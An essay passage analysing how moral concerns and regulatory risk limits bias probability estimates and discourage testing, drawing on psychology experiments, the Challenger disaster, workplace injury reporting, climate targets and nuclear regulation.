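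Another 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. They learned that the yearly chance of fire damage was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood. To make a fair profit, the company would have to charge $100, $200 or $1,000 respectively, or $430 everywhere. After participants set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest area, some learned that 70% of the people living there were Black, compared with 10% in the safest area.

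| Views on race | People | Lowered their price after learning about race |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 52 | 27 (52%) |
| Moderate | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| Conservative | 48 | 2 (4%) |

Liberals cut their price by an average of $190, and everyone else by $22. Liberals who had used the statistics before learning of the link with race were also keener than others to attend a rally for racial equality or an exhibition of African American art. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, an attempt to make up for having done something tainted. Again, participants changed a price, and nobody asked them to change the estimate of 1 in 100. An agent could think that estimate accurate and still refuse to charge Black families more because of it.

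Someone might treat the probability of extinction in the same way. She could agree that it is 2% but refuse to use it in a calculation like Jones's, in which enough economic growth makes up for the danger. Her refusal would not change the estimate.

Another experiment suggests that people may condemn someone simply for doing the calculation. In it, 228 participants judged a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. Their outrage averaged 1.5 on a seven-point scale when he quickly chose to save the boy, and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. When he instead had to choose which of two children to save, participants thought better of him for taking his time. An analyst who spends months working out how much extinction risk a richer world would justify could expect similar hostility, even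 if she concluded that no amount of money was enough.

### Believing what is good to believe

Cusimano and Lombrozo asked more directly about beliefs. They recruited 839 American adults through a website for paid online tasks and gave each person one of six stories. In one, a newlywed learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. In another, police find cocaine in a student's room, and the student tells an old friend that he is innocent.

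Participants first estimated what probability a perfectly detached computer would reach if it had all the information the main character had. They then said what the character ought to believe. In the table, higher percentages mean more optimism.

| What the character is wondering about | Most accurate estimate | What the character ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| His new marriage will last | 49% | 68% |
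| Her husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous | 30% | 39% |
| A badly behaved new pupil will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% |
| A friend accused of having cocaine is innocent | 39% | 44% |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% |

On average, participants thought the most accurate estimate was 31% and that the character ought to believe 41%. The gap was distinguishable from chance in every story except the one about the surgeon. The result for the accused friend is especially interesting because, although confidence may help a climber make his jump, it can't change whether the friend had cocaine in his room last week.

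Some of these participants may have thought, like Douglas, that values affect how much evidence a person needs. The most optimistic estimate they considered consistent with the evidence was slightly higher for the character (54%) than for the computer (50%). Their most pessimistic estimate showed no such difference, so they were not just allowing the character to be vaguer. But about 17% of all participants were willing to let morality take the place of evidence, and told the character to be more optimistic than they themselves thought the evidence allowed.

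In a second study, 1,021 people judged characters who had already made up their minds. Each story had one character with a moral reason for optimism, such as loyalty to a friend, and another who had the same information but only preferred the cheerful answer. On a seven-point scale of how justified and permissible the optimism was, participants rated it 5.0 when the character had a moral reason and 4.3 when the character had only a preference. Across all the characters, though, they rated beliefs that followed the evidence as more justified than optimistic ones, 5.2 to 4.7.

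The third study included a belief of exactly zero. Brian, a 19-year-old, learns of the 70% divorce rate and tells his friend Patrick everything he knows and feels about his marriage. Some participants read that both men believed the chance of divorce within five years was 70%, and others that both believed there was no chance. The researchers recruited 233 people and analysed the answers of the 142 who thought Brian and Patrick had roughly equal evidence. These participants put the most accurate figure at a little under 60%, yet they rated Brian more justified in believing 0% (5.2) than 70% (4.1). Their ratings for Patrick, whose own marriage was not in question, were nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.6.

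People do sometimes approve of a zero that they know the evidence doesn't support, but this doesn't show that they would approve of Ruth's. The researchers chose the marriage story because it had produced the strongest moral reasons for optimism in the earlier studies. Brian can also do a lot to save his marriage, and pessimism might make him a worse husband. Participants who thought pessimism would harm Brian's behaviour much more than Patrick's also tended to see a bigger difference between the two men's duties to be optimistic. With a deadly virus, optimism is more likely than pessimism to do harm, so the people who told Brian to believe in his marriage might well tell Ruth to expect the worst.

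Cusimano also warned, in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, that the studies show people think it is right to reason this way, not that they do it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) later argued, in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, that people also notice such reasoning in themselves and excuse it.

People can also apply stricter rules to others than to themselves. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe earlier research in which many participants inferred that a surgeon was more likely to be a man than a woman, but condemned someone else for making the same inference. A forecaster who expects such condemnation may keep her estimate but stop stating it.

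### When a worse outcome seems more likely

If Ruth's moral concern did affect her estimate, it might raise the estimate rather than lower it. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn published experiments in 2009 in which participants judged an event that people could control to be more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral, even though they could see its true chance displayed in front of them.

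Harris and his co-authors attribute the result to the consequences of error. If a danger is preventable, underestimating it can be disastrous, while overestimating it may only waste some effort, so people tend to choose the higher number. The adviser who said 10% when her evidence ranged from 1% to 11% did this deliberately. If this explanation is right, the severity of an outcome doesn't distort probability estimates in general. The tendency should disappear when nobody could act on the estimate, or when false alarms would do more damage than missed dangers.

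These results are compatible with the stories about friends and marriages. Optimism about a friend or spouse can be a form of loyalty, and a high estimate of a preventable danger can be a way of protecting people. Concern for humanity may likewise push a person's estimate of extinction risk down if she sees a low number as faith in humanity, or up if she sees a high number as a warning. Two people with the same evidence and equally good intentions could therefore err in opposite directions.

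None of these experiments tested expert forecasts of extinction. The participants were not professional forecasters, and most were setting prices or judging imaginary people. Experts may be less susceptible because they have practice separating evidence from hopes, or more susceptible because their reputations and life's work depend on the subject.

An experiment could test whether the stakes alter experts' estimates of a smaller danger, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. Researchers could give virologists the same description of the laboratory's filters, locks and safety record, and ask how likely the virus is to escape within a year. They would tell half the virologists, chosen at random, that the virus causes a mild fever, and the other half that it kills most people it infects. They would also have to say that the staff take the same precautions with either virus. If the two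 groups still gave clearly different probabilities, the stakes would have to be the cause.

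## How a required level can reward low estimates and avoided tests

A limit on risk can distort estimates even when people's feelings about the risk don't. A laboratory director with no strong views about extinction may still want a low estimate, because her project can't go ahead without one. The limit can also give her a reason not to find out how dangerous the project is.

### A free test that the director doesn't want

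Suppose Nadia directs a laboratory that plans to alter a virus to make a vaccine. The law permits the project if its estimated risk of catastrophe is at most 2%. As far as biologists know, there is a 20% chance that the altered virus would be of a dangerous type, which would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it would be harmless. The estimated risk is 20% × 10% + 80% × 0% = 2%, so Nadia may go ahead.

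A free test would show for certain whether the virus is harmless or dangerous. If it is harmless, the estimate falls to zero and the project continues. If it is dangerous, the estimate rises to 0.1 and the law stops the project. The test would therefore remove the whole risk of catastrophe, but Nadia would have a 20% chance of losing her vaccine. If she values the vaccine's benefits at 100, obeys the law, and otherwise ignores the danger, she would prefer no test at all. Her second choice would be a weaker test that catches only half of dangerous viruses and never raises a false alarm, and her last choice would be the perfect test.

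| What Nadia does | Chance that the project goes ahead | Expected benefit | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100 | 2% |
| Test that catches half of dangerous viruses | 90% | 90 | 1% |
| Perfect test | 80% | 80 | 0 |

If Nadia weighed the catastrophe herself, with no legal limit, a free test could never have negative value to her, because she could always ignore the result. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, in the same units as the benefits. If L is 2,000, the untested project is worth 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 60. Testing raises this to 80, because she would cancel the project after a bad result. If L is only 500, she would go ahead whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing to her. Under the legal limit she can't ignore a bad result, because it changes what she is allowed to do.

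Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of this kind for chance-constrained programming, a method Charnes and Cooper introduced for planning under a limit on probability. In his example, information from a sample had a negative value, and perfect information had an even lower one. Nadia's figures follow the same pattern, with −10 for the weak test and −20 for the perfect one.

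Charnes and Cooper, who invented the method, complained in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) that Blau had only sketched his wider objections. Jagannathan, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), introduced a utility function, a single scale on which the planner weighs all outcomes, and information then no longer had negative value. LaValle objected in a *Response* (1987) that a planner who maximises utility is solving a different problem from one who obeys a limit, so Blau's example still stood. Jagannathan, in his own *Response*, claimed that LaValle had relied on a misstated result, and offered a counterexample. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to interpret the value of information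 under such a limit.

LaValle seems right about Nadia. She would welcome the test if she put a high enough value on avoiding a catastrophe, but the law only requires her to keep the probability of one at or below 0.02, however little she values avoiding it.

Applying the limit to the average risk over all possible test results would remove Nadia's reason to avoid testing, but it would also let her continue with a virus she knew to be dangerous. The average is 0.02 even if she goes ahead whatever the result, so no result could put her over the limit. She could justify continuing on the grounds that the virus might have turned out harmless.

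The trouble arises because the limit violates a principle that decision theorists usually assume. Under this principle, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third possibility. Suppose project A has a benefit of 100 and a 2% risk, and project B has a benefit of 90 and no risk. Under the limit, Nadia prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she carries out the project she chose or a third one with a 3% risk. Choosing A gives a total risk of 2.5%, which is illegal, and choosing B gives 1.5%, which is legal. She has to switch to B, even though neither project has changed. Someone whose preferences switch in this way can end up worse off by learning something.

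Nadia has been honest so far. But if the evidence put the chance of the dangerous type at 21% instead of 20%, her estimate would be 0.021 and the law would stop her. Nobody can check a difference of one percentage point in a judgement like that. Directors are most tempted to lower an estimate when it is near the limit, because one whose honest estimate is 0.001 has no need to lower it, and one whose estimate is 0.3 would have to tell a very large lie.

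### The space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

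NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 missions. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers about how likely the main engines were to fail. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent engineer 1 or 2 in 100. The NASA engineers' managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

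In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA defended low figures by arguing that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The surgeon who writes 1% on the consent form because her hospital requires it is also giving a required level in place of an estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes an even plainer example from NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, who told a congressional committee five weeks after the accident that the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design objective".

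IEEE Spectrum also describes where some of the other low numbers came from. NASA planned to use a shuttle to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered spacecraft, and government rules required a safety review before any launch of nuclear material. A contractor, J. H. Wiggins, found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the study judged that newer boosters would be better and chose to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 another contractor, Teledyne, reanalysed the record for the Air Force, estimated a rate of about 1 in 100, and said that the lower figures had "no quantitative justification at all".

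The committee had a point, because engineers do fix early mistakes, and Feynman allowed for this. He reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and suggested 1 in 50 for mature designs. He thought that with great care NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably couldn't reach 1 in 1,000. The committee's assumption required at least a 17-fold improvement on the record, and the committee had no test results to support it.

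NASA wanted the shuttle to be about as safe as an airliner, and it needed to persuade a sceptical Congress and White House to keep funding it. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, told IEEE Spectrum that some of his colleagues "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed the risk by what they thought acceptable. This is direct testimony that the desired level influenced the estimates. But no rule would have grounded the shuttle if its estimated risk had been 1 in 100. The motive for low estimates probably came from the need for funding, and the target provided a convenient number. Feynman also left open the possibility that the managers sincerely believed their estimates.

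Feynman also described how officials can satisfy a safety requirement by loosening it. At first NASA seems to have followed a civil aviation rule for certifying engines, under which two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the permitted time. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the maximum, which eliminated the margin of two. Some officials argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Similarly, when hot gas had eaten a third of the way into an O-ring on an earlier flight, officials said there was a "safety factor" of three, although the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all.

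Here the cause was a different target, the launch schedule. Engineers couldn't fix the faults in time to meet both the schedule and the original safety criteria, so the criteria were relaxed. A strict limit on risk gives little protection if the same managers are held more strictly to a schedule.

### The Apollo estimate

NASA had few statistics to correct its managers with. Early in the shuttle programme, it had decided not to use probabilities in the design, partly because confirming them would have taken an impractical number of tests. So it didn't routinely collect the data needed for an estimate, such as how long each component had run. One official told IEEE Spectrum that such records were easy to get but expensive and "a big bookkeeping problem".

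The same article is the best source for a well-known story about how this began. Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during the Apollo programme, recalled that General Electric had calculated the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely as "less than 5 percent". According to Cohen, the head of NASA felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and disbanded the effort. Will Willoughby, who had been in charge of reliability and safety, agreed that this was when NASA "threw all that garbage out". Both men were speaking from memory about twenty years later, and the article doesn't quote the calculation itself.

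The calculated chance of success was almost certainly far too low for the missions that flew. NASA attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. The head of NASA may therefore have been right to distrust the number. But he could have asked what was wrong with it, and engineers could have learned which parts of the mission accounted for most of the risk.

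The evidence doesn't establish whether a target contributed to NASA's decision to stop estimating. A post in *Apollo 11's chance of failure*, an internet message board discussion, cites a 1996 work by J. R. Fragola for goals of 1 in 100 for a failed mission and 1 in 1,000 for the loss of the crew. The post says that NASA gave up on the numbers because they wouldn't add up. It gives reliabilities of 88% for the rocket, 90% for the command module and 95% for the lunar module, which together imply a failure in about one mission out of four. This is a weak source, and one in four is a long way from General Electric's figure. If NASA did have those goals, it responded to missing them by ceasing to estimate. In Cohen's account, though, NASA stopped because it feared publicity, which a frightening number could attract with or without a target.

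*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, a paper from a NASA research centre, attributes both shuttle disasters to an unnecessarily dangerous design that resulted from the decision to abandon risk analysis. That is plausible but hard to prove. Managers also launched Challenger in record cold, and they didn't need to calculate anything to refuse.

### Accidents that nobody reports

Workplaces offer far more data than spaceflight, because people get hurt at work every day. Suppose a building firm pays each crew a bonus for every month without a reported injury. The crew loses the whole bonus at the first report, and further reports that month make no difference to their pay. A worker who cuts his hand on the 28th may well bandage it himself and say nothing. A bonus for having fewer injuries than last year would also tempt people to hide some injuries, but no single report would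 cost them as much.

Good evidence shows that people hide injuries. In a 2008 study, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury records of 38 American construction contractors with medical claims. Companies had left out 47% of recordable injuries where workers thought managers took safety seriously, and 81% where workers thought they didn't. In a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said that employers or workers had pressed them to give inadequate treatment to hide or play down an injury. Companies usually don't have to record an injury that needed only first aid, so treating a cut with a bandage instead of stitches can keep it off the record.

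These studies show that people respond to the consequences of reporting, but they don't isolate the effect of aiming for zero. Deaths are a better test of that effect because a firm can hardly hide them. In *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?* (2017), Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared large British contractors with and without zero-accident policies. Working on a project with such a policy appeared to make a fatal or life-changing accident slightly more likely. Sherratt and Dainty suggested that a demand for zero might discourage people from discussing and learning from mistakes.

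The difference was slight, and even large contractors have few deaths in a year, so chance could have produced it. Contractors with zero policies may also take on more dangerous projects, or may have adopted the policy because they had a bad record. The study is a good reason to doubt that zero policies prevent many deaths, but it doesn't show that they cause any. It is reasonable to think that bonuses and punishments cause under-reporting of minor injuries, whether the target is zero or ten. A zero policy without bonuses or punishments, such as Vision Zero, gives people much less reason to hide anything.

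### The 2 °C limit

The political scientist Oliver Geden accused climate advisers in a 2015 Nature article of bending their advice to fit a target. Governments had agreed to keep global warming below 2 °C, and he argued that scientists and economists were under pressure to keep saying this was possible. In 2007 the UN's climate panel had reported that carbon dioxide emissions peaked by 2015 in its strictest group of scenarios. Emissions kept growing, but newer scenarios still met the limit because modellers assumed that people would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

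Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted these assumptions in 2014. Of 116 scenarios consistent with a good chance of staying below 2 °C, 101 relied on burning plants for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide, which hardly anyone was doing on a large scale. In *Counting Only the Hits?* (2010), Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol described a related bias. Some models find no way to meet a very strict target and so produce no cost estimate. The average published cost then comes only from the models in which the target is easiest to meet.

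Modellers replied that they were answering a conditional question. The economists Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch compared advisers to mapmakers, who show politicians the possible routes to a goal and the difficulties of each, without promising that anyone will make the journey. A scenario that includes carbon removal shows what meeting the 2 °C limit may require. In 2017 the modeller Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues called for an open debate about carbon removal, and a year later his team published scenarios that used less of it. They assumed, among other things, that people would eat less meat and use less energy, but they still couldn't eliminate the need for carbon removal.

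The target clearly caused modellers to produce such scenarios, since governments wanted to know how to meet it. This is not a distortion as long as readers see the assumptions. Geden's charge is strongest against summaries that turned "we could stay below 2 °C if this technology works" into "we can still stay below 2 °C". It is harder to say how far the target caused those summaries, because advisers also feared that politicians would give up if told the limit was out of reach, and they might have had the same fear about any ambitious goal. Anyone who read the climate scenarios closely could find the assumed carbon removal, whereas the shuttle's managers hid their hopeful assumption inside a probability.

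The 2 °C limit creates a problem like Nadia's. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so governments can only limit the probability of exceeding 2 °C. Suppose they will accept a probability of up to 50%, the response is equally likely to be weak, medium or strong, and staying below 2 °C would cost 1, 3 or 9 respectively, in invented numbers. A policy costing 3 complies because it fails only if the response is strong, a chance of one in three. If scientists discovered the true response beforehand, governments would have to pay 1, 3 or 9, which averages about 4.3. A government that wanted only to comply as cheaply as possible would prefer the scientists not to find out. If no policy could keep warming below 2 °C with a strong response, the discovery might even make compliance impossible.

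I know of no case for saying that this has held back climate research, and governments have paid for a great deal of it.

### When a requirement makes people measure

The rule about nuclear launches also did some good, because NASA disliked numerical estimates and might otherwise have made none for the whole shuttle. The rule led to a figure of 1 in 100,000, but also to Teledyne's figure of 1 in 100, three years before Challenger. A study for the Galileo launch, finished in December 1988, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two, which was very close to the eventual record. The rule required officials to examine the danger before approving a launch, but it set no maximum probability, so an honest estimate didn't automatically stop the mission.

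Nuclear power is the most important example. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It used probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and combines their probabilities. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The next year a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after the kind of small leak and human error that the study had drawn attention to.

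In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals, including one that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident. The commission also came to use a goal of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Comparing a plant with such a goal requires estimating its risk. In 1988 the commission told every operator to search its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Most operators did this with a probabilistic assessment, and many found faults they could fix cheaply.

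The goals deserve only part of the credit. The method was more than a decade older than they were, and Three Mile Island would have made regulators want more analysis anyway, but the goals gave the results a use. They were aims for the regulators' policy as a whole, and a plant that missed one didn't automatically lose its licence. An operator therefore had less to lose from an honest estimate than Nadia does, although it could still expect expensive demands from the regulator.

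### Separating the estimate from the decision

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed a clear distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Assessors would estimate how dangerous a chemical was, and managers would decide what to do about it, taking costs and politics into account. The committee advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, where they might answer questions that didn't matter to regulators. It preferred written assessments, open to the public and to outside reviewers, and general guidelines for handling gaps in the evidence, agreed before anyone applied them to a particular chemical.

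Separating the two jobs would have helped at NASA, where a committee with an interest in launching chose the failure rate for the boosters. It wouldn't help with Nadia's test, because even if her assessor honestly reported 0.02, Nadia would still decide whether to test. The separation protects the estimate only if the assessor can also order a test, or if the decision-maker has to explain in public why nobody ran one.

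Regulators can also fix the limit before anyone makes an estimate, as Kent suggested for physics experiments. If NASA had been unable to redefine what counted as a failed turbine blade, the cracks would have forced it to redesign the blades or delay flights. IEEE Spectrum lists launch criteria that nobody can waive among the lessons of Challenger. But a limit set in advance may turn out to be a bad one, so regulators need some way to change it. They could apply any change only to later projects, which would remove the temptation to change the limit for the sake of the current one. Setting the limit early also means everyone knows what number to aim for, so it works best when the estimate comes from someone other than the people who must meet the limit.

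Feynman found a good model of independence inside NASA. One group wrote the shuttle's software, and a separate group looked for faults, testing it as a suspicious customer would. The second group treated any error as serious and investigated how it had arisen. Only about six unexpected errors reached its tests in the history of the programme. Feynman saw no sign in the software work of the gradual self-deception he found with the boosters and engines, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

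An independent estimator needs control over the assumptions, access to the data and a budget that doesn't depend on the answer. Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee these conditions. Wiggins was an outside contractor, and its overseers still chose the crucial number. Outsiders may also have their own biases. A reviewer who will be blamed for any accident, but gets no credit for a useful project, has a reason to estimate too high.

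Sometimes people inside the organisation already have the best information. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged this advice, and the company's managers overruled it. A right to send a written disagreement to a more senior official might have helped, because the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' original advice. American aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 they have been able to send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and those who report promptly usually escape a penalty for an unintentional violation. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports. This shows that people will report problems when they are protected, though protection can't guarantee that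 anyone will act on the reports.

### Making ignorance expensive

Under all of these measures, Nadia still gains by not knowing. Charging her for risk instead of limiting it would change that. If she had to pay 20 for each percentage point of estimated risk, the untested project would bring her 100 − 40 = 60 and the tested one 80, so she would choose to test. She would have to pay before starting.

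Climate economists have developed a similar approach, called cost-risk analysis, partly because new information can have negative value under a fixed target. The planner may exceed the target but incurs a penalty, which should grow with the size of the excess. If the penalty depended only on whether warming passed 2 °C, a planner who learned that 2 °C was out of reach would have no reason to prevent 4 °C. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes the latest version, by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz, which adds known damage to farming, health and workers' productivity as a separate cost. That damage accounts for 58% of the risk implied by a 2 °C target with a 65% chance of success, and the penalty covers the rest. With an updated climate model, the older version of the method and a fixed target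 led to nearly the same results, so replacing a fixed limit with a penalty need not weaken policy.

As with Huemer's weights, a large enough benefit can then justify any risk. If each percentage point of risk counts as 20 against a project, a known 10% risk of catastrophe counts as 200, so a project with a benefit of 300 could go ahead.

Requiring proof of safety keeps the limit and still rewards testing. The regulator treats an untested virus as the dangerous type, with a risk of 0.1, so Nadia has an 80% chance of approval if she tests and none if she doesn't. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite rule. They later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. They had too little data from cold launches to prove either, so under the usual rule the shuttle would have stayed on the ground.

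Few tests are perfect, so the regulator also has to say how much proof is enough. Suppose Nadia must show that there is at most a 5% chance that the virus is dangerous. The weak test doesn't meet this requirement, because a virus that passes it still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. A test that catches 79% of dangerous viruses just meets it. Nadia will choose this test over a perfect one, because it gives her an 84% chance of approval instead of 80%. She might also repeat a test until the virus passes, unless she has to register every test beforehand and publish all the results.

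The rule does harm when the virus is harmless but no good test exists. Nadia would then have to give up a vaccine that would have hurt nobody, and people might die without it. This could happen often with dangers to all of humanity, because nobody can test directly whether something would cause extinction. The regulator could accept evidence about parts of the danger, such as whether the virus spreads between animals or survives outside a laboratory. It could also let Nadia start with a version that can't reproduce. But accepting whatever evidence happens to be available would give her no reason to look for better evidence, while accepting none would turn the burden of proof into a ban.
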